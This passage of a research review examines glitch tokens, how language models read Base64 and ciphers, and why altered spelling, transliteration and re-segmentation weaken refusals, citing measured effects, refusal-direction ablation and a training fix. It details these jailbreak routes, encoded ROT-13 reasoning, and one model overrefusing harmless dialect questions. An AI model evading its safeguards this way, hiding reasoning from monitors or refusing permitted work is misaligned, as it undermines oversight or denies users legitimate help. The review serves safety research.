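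They then asked each model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of its vocabulary. They counted a token as confirmed if the model always gave it a probability below 1% in prompts where a normal token would be very likely. Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

The main cause seems to be a mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. GPT-J, which used GPT-2's tokenizer, had 200 confirmed tokens of this kind, compared with 67 in the largest GPT-2 model. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose tokenizer and model were both trained on the Pile, had 10. Byte-pair encoding also leaves intermediate fragments in the vocabulary. To build the username " TheNitromeFan", GPT-2's tokenizer first had to create " TheNitrome", which almost never appears on its own.

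Tokens can be under-trained to different degrees. Land and Bartolo had the training counts for one version of OLMo, and their measures tracked those counts across the whole range, from unseen tokens to very common ones. A rare capitalized form of a common word may therefore be mildly under-trained.

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a much broader test, counting a token as faulty if a model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. By this standard, 12% to 20% of the vocabulary was faulty in each of ten open models. Llama 3.1 8B had 22,026 such tokens, about 40 times as many as Land and Bartolo had confirmed in Llama 3 8B. Many of these tokens are probably trained well enough for ordinary use, since a model can use a word correctly without being able to spell it.

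One of their examples is "fortawesome", an icon library whose name was a single faulty token. When they asked a model about it, the model described a game about building forts, but it described the library when they wrote the name as "fort awesome".

Tang and colleagues replaced each such token with a sequence of well-trained tokens that spell the same string, which fixed 85% of them on average. Splitting a token makes it easier to spell and count, but the replacement also fixed 82% of the tokens that the models had failed to repeat. On questions about names that contained faulty tokens, the average accuracy of five models rose from 44% to 69%.

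When a word's single token is under-trained, a split with low canonicity may be the better input. This contradicts the usual assumption that a split word should come to resemble the whole one.

Newer models may still have such tokens. Tang and colleagues cite users' reports of similar failures in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. Outsiders can't inspect these models' embedding tables, so they can't establish the cause from these reports.

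### Which pieces, and how many

Splitting a word into more pieces generally gives the early layers more to merge, but the choice of pieces matters at least as much. Tang and colleagues compared several ways to split faulty tokens in three models. Undoing the tokenizer's last merge fixed 38% to 44% of them, splitting them into single characters fixed 48% to 54%, and choosing the best available pieces for each token fixed 85% to 89%.

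Pieces that work well alone can also fail together. To narrow the candidates, Tang and colleagues scored each piece and each pair of neighboring pieces by how often the model failed on it. Leaving out the pair scores lowered the repair rate in Qwen3.8 27B from 87.5% to 81.7%.

Failures like show · n, where Llama 2 treated the "n" as the start of a new word, suggest one reason why neighbors matter. A short last piece is harder to merge when it often begins other words, because the earlier piece has to override the model's strong tendency to start a new word there. This conflict arises early in the network, where Busigin and Pinter's probe could already separate most extreme successes from failures.

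The effects of the number of pieces and their familiarity are hard to separate in whole prompts. Alternating capitals, which greatly reduce some models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions, produce pieces that are both short and rare. A tokenizer splits the text people type, so a small change in spelling can lead to a good split or a bad one.

### Encoded text has no familiar pieces

Encoded text such as Base64 presents a different problem. Base64 is a standard way to write any data with 64 ordinary characters, and programmers use it to put images or files inside text. It splits every three bytes (24 bits) into four groups of six bits and writes each group as one character.

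| Text | Base64 |
|---|---|
| now | bm93 |
| Now | Tm93 |
| ␣now | IG5vdw== |

In this example, capitalizing the word changes only the first character of its Base64 encoding, but adding a leading space changes the whole encoding because it shifts each letter's bits into different groups. The same word therefore has three very different encodings, depending on its position in the text. In each full group of four characters, the middle two each combine bits from two neighboring letters. When early layers combine sign · ature, both pieces are familiar from other spellings of the word. The tokens of a Base64 string lack this familiarity, so the model needs some other way to connect them with English words.

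Current models can nevertheless read encoded text. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families each recovered 86 or 87 of 87 messages written in Base64, and 53 to 55 of 56 in hexadecimal, which writes each byte as two characters. Models also seem able to read simple letter-shifting ciphers. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?* (2026), Sweigart informally tried one harmless sentence with every letter moved 13 places along the alphabet, and even chat models without extended reasoning could read it.

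A model's familiarity with an encoding seems to matter more than how many tokens the encoding takes. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that Morse code multiplies the number of tokens by 6.9, yet the better models could read it. They did far worse on the Bacon cipher, which writes each letter as a pattern of two symbols. The paper's explanation is that Morse code, unlike the Bacon cipher, is common in training text.

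### How a model might read Base64

A model could turn the tokens of a Base64 message into English words in its early layers, as it does with split words. It could instead have learned features specific to Base64, or it could decode the message piece by piece as it writes.

The clearest evidence for specific features comes from dictionary learning, which describes a model's activations as sums of many features, only a few of them active at a time. In 2023, Anthropic published results on its Transformer Circuits Thread from applying this method to a one-layer transformer. One feature responded quite specifically to Base64 and made Base64-like next tokens more likely, and a separate feature responded to hexadecimal strings. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a feature very similar to the Base64 one (correlation 0.85).

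Two other features were active in Base64. One responded to single digits and relied on a quirk of the tokenizer. If the vocabulary has a token for "78", a lone "7" is unlikely to be followed by "8", because the tokenizer would have merged them. The other responded to strings that decode to readable text, typically code.

These features let the model recognize Base64 and predict more of it. They don't show that it could translate "bm93" into "now", and a one-layer model probably couldn't. Recognition may be a useful first step in larger models, because the same characters mean different things in Base64 and in English.

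There is better evidence that models can decode text as they write. *base64bench*, a 2025 test of many kinds of text, found that leading models could decode Base64 fairly accurately without tools or separate reasoning. They also decoded some random strings, which they can't have memorized, so they seem to follow the encoding rule at least partly. But because the answer in such a test is the decoded text, a model has to work out only the next few characters at each step, and it can then read what it has already written in plain English. It can therefore do well without having understood the whole message beforehand.

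Some evidence suggests that models can also translate ciphers internally. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning in ROT-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places. They used the logit lens, which compares a hidden state from the middle of the network with the output vectors to see which word it points toward. As the model wrote an encoded word, its hidden states pointed toward the English word, most clearly around layer 58 of 80 and much less at layer 40.

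So in this model the English word came first and the cipher after it, which is the reverse of reading. Because the questions were in plain English, the result is little evidence about the early layers. Fang and Marks also note that light fine-tuning of a model that reasoned in English may have favored this solution.

*ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) studied reading more directly, by replacing some of the tokens in a prompt's examples with unrelated ones. Six models did slightly but consistently better when the replacement followed a fixed, reversible rule than when it couldn't be undone. The researchers also found signs of decoding inside the models. Because the rule was new, the models had to infer it from the prompt. However, each substitute stood for a whole token, which makes the task simpler than reading Base64.

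Models can also fail to reason well in an encoding they can read. Guo et al. found in *All Code, No Thought* that models could translate ciphered text accurately into English but still lose much of their accuracy when they had to reason in the cipher.

The best-supported account of Base64 is that a model recognizes the format and decodes the message as it writes. To test whether it also understands the message before writing, a researcher could ask a question in Base64, allow only a one-word answer, and search the hidden states for the English words, as Yang and colleagues did with single letters. Patching in the hidden states from a different encoded question would then show whether the answer depends on those states.

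## Competing explanations of why altered spelling weakens refusals

Chat models often refuse harmful requests less reliably when the spelling, spacing or script changes. The lower refusal rate doesn't show why, because a model that misunderstood the request and a model that understood and answered it both count as not refusing. The four main explanations differ on where the failure occurs between reading the words and starting the reply, so they depend on how a model produces a refusal.

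### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the source of refusals in 13 open chat models. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and calculated

r = (average of h on harmful instructions) − (average of h on harmless instructions)

Here h is the residual stream in one layer, at one of the fixed template tokens between the user's text and the reply. They calculated this difference for every layer and every such token, and the refusal direction is the one that controlled refusal best.

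Removing the direction from the residual stream made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The direction therefore influences refusal rather than only correlating with it.

Later studies found more than one such direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for them with gradient descent instead of taking averages. They found regions in which every direction controls refusal, as well as separate directions that keep their effect when a researcher intervenes on the others.

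In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues calculated directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that were harmful, beyond the model's abilities or too vague to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of them still raised the refusal rate in much the same way, and the main difference was how the model worded its refusals. Removing the safety direction mostly stopped safety refusals, but the model still refused 30% to 50% of the requests that were vague or beyond its abilities.

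A weak signal along the usual direction is therefore good evidence that the usual trigger didn't fire, but another component could still produce a refusal.

### Recognizing harm and refusing are separate

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that harmfulness and refusal have distinct representations, although researchers had often assumed that the refusal direction also represents harmfulness. They compared hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last template token before the reply. When a model answered a harmful request, its hidden state at the first position resembled those for other harmful requests, but at the second it resembled those for harmless requests that the model also answered. In Llama 2, the harmfulness direction from the first position and the refusal direction from the second had a cosine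 similarity of only about 0.1.

Zhao and colleagues tested what each direction does by following an instruction with a question about whether the instruction could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No", and it normally answered "No" for harmless instructions. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

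The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgment. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence, because "No" is also a natural way to refuse, and the refusal direction could have made that word more likely whatever the model judged. In an online discussion, Zhao and colleagues accepted that the refusal direction may act quite superficially, by making refusal words more likely.

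Other studies also find that signs of safety concern and signs of refusal can occur separately. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) reports signs of safety concern inside a medical model while it was still reading a request. They appeared in 11 of the 14 requests that it refused, in none of 20 harmless ones, and in six harmful requests that it answered. Signs of refusal mostly appeared only once the model began to reply.

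*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to make refusals more robust, found that some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past refusals) weaken only the refusal signal, while one that obscures the request weakens both the refusal and harmfulness signals. With that jailbreak, a moderate harmfulness signal returned as the model wrote its answer. A model may therefore still process the meaning of a request even if the harmfulness signal is missing at the end of the prompt.

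### The model can't recover the words

The simplest explanation is that the altered spelling prevents the model from recognizing the words. This assumes that refusal depends on recognizing certain words or the meaning they form. The refusal mechanism would still work, but the altered text would not trigger it.

There is good evidence that refusal depends partly on individual words. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took prompts that eight models had answered and added an unrelated word associated with harm. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points. In Qwen3.5 4B, the hidden state at the added word barely predicted whether the model would refuse. Most of the change in the hidden state just before the reply came from MLP blocks in late layers. Apparently the model first identifies the word, and the word's effect on refusal arises later, so a word that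 the model never identifies would have no such effect.

Models fail to recover words in some unusual forms. Mistral 7B, for instance, did no better than guessing on science questions that it received letter by letter. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) uses the term "semantic recovery failure" for the loss of the harmfulness signal that results from such failures. It argues that this loss explains the weaker refusals for several languages written in Latin letters, although most of its internal measurements come from ordinary translations.

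If this explanation is right, a model should do badly when asked what the altered text means, misunderstand harmless requests written in the same form, and give confused or off-topic replies to harmful ones. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) use the term "safety-by-failure" for models that seem safe only because they don't understand harmful requests.

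*SpeechJBB* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models that take spoken input. When speakers mixed languages, off-topic replies to harmless requests rose from 4.6% to 16.7%, so the models understood the requests less well. Harmful answers also became somewhat more common, which poor comprehension alone can't explain.

A model could also understand most of a request and misread only the word that made it harmful. It would then fluently answer a harmless version of the request, which a careless grader might count as compliance.

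If a model can't decode the altered spelling, asking it to do so before answering should do little to restore refusals. Refusals should return if a separate program supplies the ordinary spelling.

### Safety training covered too few forms

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes an explanation called "mismatched generalization". Pretraining uses far more text, and more varied text, than safety training, so a model can learn to follow requests in forms where it has not learned to refuse them. On this view, the model understands the altered request and answers it as it would any other.

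It isn't obvious why understanding should carry over to a new form of a word when refusal doesn't. Schäfer and colleagues found that the effects of fine-tuning carried over between duplicated tokens, and the effects of refusal training should too if "now" and an altered "now" lead to the same internal representation. The explanation therefore works only if some trace of the unusual form remains and affects refusal. Lee and Lee did find such traces in the hidden states of models, where they could detect misspellings even when the models answered the misspelled questions correctly.

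The failure could occur before or after the model recognizes harm. Its judgment of harm might itself be limited to familiar forms, or it might recognize the harm without refusing. Ifebi and colleagues describe refusal as a threshold:

refuse if r · h > t

where r is the refusal direction, h is the hidden state and t is the threshold. They use the term "subthreshold activation" for a harmful request that produces a usable harmfulness signal but too little activity along r.

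Something similar seems to happen in languages with little training data. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found that a harmfulness direction derived from widely used languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in languages such as Swahili and Yoruba. But harmful requests scored lower along it than in widely used languages, and the models refused them about half as often. The study compared languages rather than spellings, so it only makes the mechanism plausible for altered spelling.

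The explanation also assumes that models answer by default when they meet an unfamiliar form, which is not always true. In *Mizan* (2026), a test of Iraqi Arabic, Claude Fable 5 refused seven harmless questions about the meaning of everyday dialect words, including *hassa* ("now"). None of the 26 other systems refused any. *Mizan* suggests that safety training without the dialect had made the dialect's ordinary words look suspicious. If so, gaps in safety training can cause too many refusals as well as too few.

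If refusals weaken because safety training covered too few written forms, the model should understand altered spelling well, answer harmless requests normally, and answer some harmful ones competently. We would not expect those competent answers to harmful requests if the model had failed to recover the words. Decoding the request first should restore refusals because it puts the request into a form that safety training covered.

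### The model can recover the meaning but usually doesn't

Bin Safi (2026) proposes in *Recoverable but Unused* that a model may be able to work out the meaning of an altered request but not do so when it replies normally. On this account, an instruction to translate or interpret the text starts a process that the request alone doesn't. Refusal depends on what the model works out in ordinary processing, so the altered request doesn't trigger it.

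Howe and Wingate's models are a precedent, since they could translate between copies of a vocabulary even though what they learned in one copy did not fully transfer to another.

Testing this explanation requires two measurements. The first, meaning identification, tests whether the model can pick the meaning of a rewritten request from several options. The model doesn't write a response, so a refusal can't affect the score. The second, engagement, is the share of responses that answer or refuse the request actually made. If the explanation is right, meaning identification should be high and engagement low, as Bin Safi reports.

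One objection is that a model might pick the right option from a list by recognizing a few fragments of the request, so it could score highly without fully recovering the words. Bin Safi acknowledges that the representation the model uses to choose may not be the one that drives refusal. Asking the model to write out the request in normal spelling is a stricter test in one respect, because it provides no options, but a model can convert letters by rule without understanding the result.

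If this explanation is right, the harmfulness signal should be weak when the model replies directly and stronger after it decodes the text. Most replies should be off-topic, including replies to harmless requests with the same altered spelling. Having the model decode the text first should restore refusals to the extent that the decoding is accurate.

### The meaning arrives too late

A model might also recover the words in ordinary processing, but only after the layers that determine whether it refuses. Information moves through the layers in one direction, so a late layer can't send the meaning back to an earlier layer at the same position. But each token the model writes enters the first layer at the next position, so a model that recognizes the harm too late to affect the start of its reply could still refuse partway through.

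This explanation works only if refusal depends on what the model has recognized by a certain layer, and the model recognizes altered words only after that layer. *AnchorRep* (2026), which proposes a defense against jailbreaks, cites earlier research that places word processing in roughly the first 30% of layers, meaning and safety-related features between 40% and 60%, and output preparation after 65%. Aziz and colleagues likewise found that removing the harmfulness direction reduced refusals most in the middle layers.

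The refusal may form in later layers than the model's representation of harmfulness. In the multilingual model that *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined, harmful and harmless requests were most separated at layer 9. The change that accompanied refusal was almost at right angles to the harmfulness direction and grew about sixfold between layers 11 and 18. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a probe could identify a request as harmful at layer 16, but running or skipping a single later layer could determine whether the model refused.

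These results make late assembly an unlikely explanation for ordinary split words. Layer 13 is about 40% of the way through Llama 2 7B, but the model puts most split words together by layer 6. Late assembly is more plausible for text in single letters, because Llama 3.2 3B recovers most such words only in its middle and late layers. But none of these studies compares the layer where a model recovers an altered word with the layer where it decides to refuse.

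If late assembly is the explanation, the model should understand altered spelling fairly well and give on-topic answers, some of them harmful. The harmfulness signal should appear, but in deeper layers than for normal spelling. Decoding the text first should restore refusals because the network then receives the words in their normal form from the first layer.

### What would tell the explanations apart

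The predictions assume that each explanation acts alone.

| What to measure | Words not recovered | Narrow safety training | Recovery not used | Late assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning identification | Poor | Good | Good | Fairly good |
| Replies to harmless requests in the same form | Often off-topic | Normal | Often off-topic | Mostly normal |
| Harmfulness signal before the reply | Weak or absent | Often present, though perhaps weaker than usual | Weak until the model decodes the text | Present, but in later layers than usual |
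| Replies to harmful requests | Off-topic or confused | On-topic, some harmful | Off-topic or confused | On-topic, some harmful, perhaps with a refusal partway through |
| Effect of decoding first | Little, unless another program decodes | Refusals return | Refusals return if the decoding is accurate | Refusals return |

If refusals return when the model decodes the text first, it was able to decode the text, which is evidence against a complete failure to recover the words. The other three explanations all predict this result, so it can't distinguish between them. Replies to harmless requests are more informative, since they show whether the model normally understands the altered spelling, without interference from safety training.

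Narrow safety training and late assembly are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because both predict that the model will understand the request and answer it. One test would be to patch an altered word's vector from a late layer into an earlier one. Refusals should return if the problem is lateness, but they may not if the problem is a trace of the unusual form, because the patched vector could still carry that trace.

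More than one explanation may be true, even for a single model. Bin Safi's results suggest that models mostly fail to use the meaning of forms they read poorly, while gaps in safety training may matter more for forms they read well.

### Which explanations involve canonicalization

Canonicalization fails most clearly when the model can't recover the words at all. It also fails when the model can connect the different forms if asked but doesn't do so in ordinary processing. With late assembly, the model does connect the forms, but they are still separate in the layers that refusal depends on.

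If narrow safety training is the cause, the model has recognized the words and can use their meaning, so canonicalization has succeeded for comprehension. The problem is how later processing responds to the remaining trace of the unusual form. Merging the forms more thoroughly might help by weakening that trace, but the direct fix would be safety training on a wider range of written forms. That training would help much less if the model doesn't recover the words when it replies.

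## What tests of those explanations have found

Bin Safi counted refusals, on-topic replies and off-topic replies separately for ten open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model received the same 200 harmful requests in six forms. These were ordinary Arabic, Hindi and English; Arabic and Hindi in Latin letters; and English with digits in place of some letters.

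Each rewriting rules out a different objection. Arabic written in Latin letters has no fixed standard, so a model's ability to read it may depend on how much of it was in the training data. The Hindi version follows a fixed rule, which a model could in principle apply without seeing many examples. Poor knowledge of the language can't explain any difficulty a model has with the English version.

| Written form | Refused | Off topic | On topic | Unusable |
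|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| English with digits | 48% | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| Arabic | 93% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Arabic in Latin letters | 25% | 64% | 5% | 6% |
| Hindi | 93% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 32% | 58% | 9% | 2% |

Refusals fell from 98% to 48% on the English pair and from 93% to 25% on the Arabic pair, and off-topic text replaced most of the lost refusals. The on-topic column includes harmless replies such as safety warnings. A language model judge found specific, usable harmful content in 116 of the 12,000 responses (1%). The highest rate for any one model was 4.5% on a rewritten form and 5% on an ordinary one. If Bin Safi had counted every response that wasn't a refusal as harmful, the harmful rate for Latin-letter Arabic would have been about 75%.

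A 96-token limit could have cut off some responses before they became specific. But the rate was still only 1.5% in a further 750 responses to rewritten requests, which had a 256-token limit.

### Measuring comprehension without a reply

Refusals are a poor measure of comprehension. If researchers count every refusal as a sign of understanding, they can't test whether models refuse what they understand, because they have partly assumed the answer.

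Meaning identification avoids this problem because the model writes no reply. The model is given a rewritten request and four possible meanings in the ordinary script. Bin Safi then checks which answer letter it assigns the highest probability. The three wrong options are other harmful requests that share as many words as possible with the right one. Each question appears four times, with the right answer in a different position each time, because small models often favor certain letters. Gemma 3 1B, for instance, chose B in only 2 of 180 questions.

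As a check, the models answered questions in which one option was an exact copy of the text. Six of the 18 combinations of model and rewriting failed this check, and Bin Safi reports no score for them. For the other 12, the table shows the share of requests identified, followed by the share engaged (answered or refused).

| Model | Arabic in Latin letters | Hindi in Latin letters | English with digits |
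|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | | 80.5% / 44% | |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.5% / 4% | 96.5% / 16% | 79.5% / 18% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.5% / 10% | 95% / 22% | 82% / 22% |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.5% / 16% | 97.5% / 28% | 82.5% / 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% / 20% | 55.5% / 32% | |

Identification exceeded engagement by 22 to 80.5 points. These gaps are somewhat too large, because a model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time. If a model either knows the answer or guesses at random, then

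share it knows = (score − 25%) ÷ 75%

Correcting for guessing lowers Llama 3.1 8B's score on Latin-letter Arabic to 23%, barely above the 20% of requests it engaged with. Guessing therefore accounts for most of the smallest gap between score and engagement. The same correction lowers Qwen3 4B's score only to 71%, still far above its 4% engagement rate.

The evidence that models can identify far more than they engage comes mainly from the three Qwen models, which account for nine of the twelve results.

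A model might also match the sounds of a word written in Latin letters to the options without understanding the word. To prevent this, Bin Safi repeated the test on the Arabic and Hindi requests with the options in English. The scores fell to between 47% and 75.5%, but the Qwen models still identified many more requests than they engaged with.

Identifying the meaning of a rewritten request also had only a limited connection with refusing it. Models refused 18% of the requests they had identified and 8% of the others.

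Across the ten models, the refusal rate for harmful requests in Latin-letter Arabic had a 0.96 correlation with engagement on harmless requests in the same form. The models that ignored harmful requests also went off topic on harmless ones. If narrow safety training were the main reason they ignored the harmful requests, they should have handled the harmless ones normally.

### Decoding the request first

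If a model can recover the meaning of a rewritten request but normally doesn't, making it recover the meaning should bring refusals back. Bin Safi tested this on five models with 50 harmful requests per rewriting. Each model first converted a request to its ordinary form and was then given that conversion as the request. Refusals rose in eleven of the fifteen combinations of model and rewriting, stayed the same in one and fell in three. The table averages the published results over the five models. The last column shows how closely the models' conversions matched the correct text, where 1 is a perfect match.

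| Rewriting | Refused as rewritten | Refused after decoding | Refused in ordinary form | Accuracy of decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi in Latin letters | 33% | 67% | 93% | 0.90 |
| English with digits | 51% | 59% | 99% | 0.78 |
| Arabic in Latin letters | 22% | 24% | 93% | 0.65 |

When the models decoded the text before answering, refusals doubled for Hindi but barely changed for Arabic, where the conversions often contained mistakes. If a model turned a harmful word into a harmless one, it answered the harmless version. Across the fifteen combinations, refusals recovered more where decoding was more accurate (correlation 0.62). The worst result was for Llama 3.2 3B on English with digits, where refusals fell from 74% to 42% after poor decoding. Leaving out that case lowers the correlation only slightly, to about 0.58.

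The models had a usable ability to handle Latin-letter Hindi that they didn't normally apply. The evidence for a similar ability with Latin-letter Arabic is weaker. The Qwen models could usually pick the right meaning from a list but couldn't reliably produce it themselves, and it is debatable whether picking from a list counts as recovering the words.

### When the usual mechanism explains little

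Models still refuse some of the rewritten requests. To test whether these refusals come from the usual mechanism, Bin Safi disabled the refusal direction found with ordinary text and checked which of them disappeared.

The result depended on how well the model read the rewritten form. Most of the models read Arabic written in Latin letters poorly. For requests in this form, disabling the model's usual refusal direction removed 45% to 100% of the remaining refusals in three Gemma models, while disabling a random direction had no effect. The usual refusal mechanism still works on these requests, but most of them never trigger it.

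Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.2 3B both read English written with digits well. Disabling the English refusal direction removed 29% of refusals of this text in Gemma and none in Llama. Bin Safi concludes that when a model reads a written form well, its refusals depend largely on something other than this direction. These low rates don't seem to be caused by the direction generally losing its effect on unfamiliar input, because refusal directions often worked across languages. For example, disabling the English direction in Qwen3 8B removed 92% of refusals in Arabic.

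This second finding needs more support. In Llama, disabling the English direction removed only 22% to 30% of refusals even in ordinary English, which left little room for a smaller effect on other written forms. The results for Gemma 2 9B conflict. In one comparison, disabling the direction removed 94% of refusals in ordinary English and 26% in English with digits. In a control test with slightly different settings and a different scoring method, it removed only 26% in ordinary English. If the control figure is right, disabling the direction has about the same small effect on both forms.

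Dictionary learning gives separate evidence that the forms remain partly distinct inside the models. The 100 most active features for the ordinary version of a request and the 100 for its rewritten version had an overlap of 0.21 to 0.54, compared with 0.59 to 0.77 for two paraphrases in the same script. Changing the script reduced the overlap more than changing the language did. Harmless requests showed the same pattern, so the forms remain partly distinct in these models whether or not a request is harmful.

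### Safe handling and failure to understand

An independent evaluation produced similar results for other altered forms. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, Maddula (2026) gave five models 300 harmful requests in seven forms and sorted the 10,500 responses into harmful answers, safe responses, failures to understand, and responses too unclear to classify.

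Mistral 7B produced 85% of all the harmful answers, and it gave them to 91% of the requests even when these were written in ordinary text. Its refusals were already so weak that its results are little help in judging how unusual text weakens them. The table therefore also gives the rates for the other four models, calculated from the published counts.

| Form | Harmful, all five | Harmful, without Mistral | Not understood, all five | Not understood, without Mistral |
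|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 22.9% | 5.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Emoji added | 20.3% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Invisible characters added | 17.2% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Look-alike foreign letters | 16.9% | 6.4% | 6.3% | 3.3% |
| Digits for letters | 2.4% | 0.9% | 36.5% | 24.5% |
| Mixed changes | 2.4% | 0.0% | 34.5% | 22.4% |
| Base64 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 65.6% | 57.8% |

No altered form clearly increased harmful answers in the four models other than Mistral. The slight increase for look-alike letters was not significant in any single model. The forms that the models understood least also led to very few harmful answers, which a simple safety score would count as success. With Base64, models often wrote that they had decoded the message, then answered a request that was not in it. For example, Mistral 7B gave a recipe for tomato sauce, and Gemma 3 4B planned a pineapple-themed birthday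 party.

In the two Gemma models, emoji and invisible characters reduced harmful answers, and safe responses replaced them. But some of the forms also changed the wording around the request, so the characters alone may not explain the change.

Maddula included no harmless requests for comparison, so the models' failures to understand could reflect either a general difficulty with the text or something specific to harmful requests. The automatic judge may also have counted too many of these failures. A human annotator checked 29 responses it had labeled this way on the three hardest forms, agreed with 19 of the labels, and judged six of the other ten responses to be safe. Maddula also used compressed versions of the models, which may have read altered text less well than the originals.

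Much of the contrast with the *Minionese* benchmark comes from how the studies count successful attacks. Ifebi and colleagues report attack success rates of 97% to 99% in Llama 3.1 8B for Chinese, Korean and Hindi written in Latin letters. They count any coherent response that isn't a refusal as a success, including fluent text that is off-topic. Bin Safi found that the same model failed to refuse 91% of requests in Latin-letter Hindi, close to their result, but only 4.5% of its responses contained specific harmful content. The two studies used different conversions and requests, so the figures aren't exactly comparable.

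The way *Minionese* converted some languages may also be flawed. Yoruba already uses Latin letters, so converting it to Latin script should change little. Yet in Qwen2.5 7B, the success rate for Yoruba fell from 75% for ordinary translations to 0% for the converted ones.

Both studies conclude that the refusal mechanism is intact but receives too little input, though they disagree about why. Ifebi and colleagues think that writing a language in Latin letters destroys the model's representation of harm, while Bin Safi finds that models can often recover the meaning if asked.

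The problem seems different in languages with little training data, where a harmfulness signal remains but is weaker than usual. Aziz and colleagues strengthened this signal whenever a simple classifier labeled a request harmful. After calibration with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language, the models refused 67% of harmful requests, up from 44%, and 13% of harmless ones, up from 10%.

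The remaining failures had different causes in different models. In Gemma 2 9B, the classifier had missed 94% of the requests that the model still failed to refuse. In Qwen2.5 7B, the classifier had caught 68% of these requests, but the stronger signal didn't produce a refusal. Aziz and colleagues scored only refusals, so some responses they count as failures may have been off topic.

### Changing only the segmentation

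Changing a word's spelling changes both the text and its tokens. To isolate the effect of the tokens, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, changed only the token boundaries in 200 harmful requests and left every character the same. They tested these requests on OLMo 2 7B.

The model gave no unsafe answers with normal tokens, but it gave them in 22.8% of attempts with heavy random re-segmentation. An automated search for the segmentations that most weakened refusals raised the figure to 40%. A separate safety model classified these answers as unsafe, so unlike most responses in Bin Safi's experiment, they were not simply off topic.

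Wolf and colleagues then used two probes on the last layer to see what had changed inside the model. One distinguished harmful from harmless requests, and the other sorted the harmful requests into six topics. Always guessing the most common topic would be right 35% of the time.

| Segmentation | Harmful requests recognized | Topic correct |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% | 76% |
| Random | 60% | 57% |
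| Found by search | 32% | 59% |

Random re-segmentation weakened both the recognition of harm and the identification of topic, so some of the damage was probably a general loss of comprehension. Segmentations found by the search almost halved the recognition of harm again but made the topic no harder to identify. A model can therefore retain the rough subject of a request while losing the signal that leads to refusal. However, sorting requests into six broad topics is a crude test of meaning, and the model may have misread details that made a request harmful.

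The first probe also can't show whether the model had detected the harm. It reads the last position before the reply, where Zhao and colleagues found that models represent refusal more than harmfulness. A second probe at the end of the user's instruction would help separate the two.

The later part of the refusal mechanism still worked. When Wolf and colleagues added the refusal direction to 80 requests that the model had answered unsafely, it refused 79% of them, and unsafe answers fell to 5%. Adding a random direction of the same length produced no refusals.

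People typing into an ordinary chat window can't choose the token boundaries, so these results are better evidence about the mechanism than about everyday risk. A second experiment, closer to real typing, used random letter substitutions and let the tokenizer divide the text as usual. The substitutions raised the rate of unsafe answers from 0% to 19.5%.

### Training refusals to carry over

Wolf and colleagues also trained OLMo 2 7B to respond to re-segmented requests as it did to normal ones. In one version, a frozen copy of the model reads the normal tokens while the model in training reads the altered ones. The training reduces

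loss = Σ KL(frozen copy's predictions, new model's predictions)

where KL is the divergence between two sets of next-token probabilities, and the sum runs over the positions of a response that the frozen copy wrote. The method needs no labels or model answers, since it only extends the model's existing behavior to other segmentations. The results depended heavily on which requests were in the training data.

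| Training | Unsafe answers: searched segmentations | Unsafe answers: letter substitutions | Harmful requests recognized by the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 19.5% | 32% |
| Harmless requests only | 31.5% | 26.5% | 33% |
| Harmless and harmful requests | 2.0% | 0.0% | 92% |

The middle row matters most for canonicalization. Training on harmless requests removed about three quarters of the distance between the last-layer vectors for harmful requests in their normal and re-segmented forms, but unsafe answers fell only slightly because refusal depended on part of the remaining difference. When training also included harmful requests, the distance nearly vanished and refusals returned.

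The training never included misspellings, so the last row suggests that re-segmented and misspelled text cause related problems. This fits Zheng and colleagues' proposal that models process re-segmented text as if it contained spelling mistakes.

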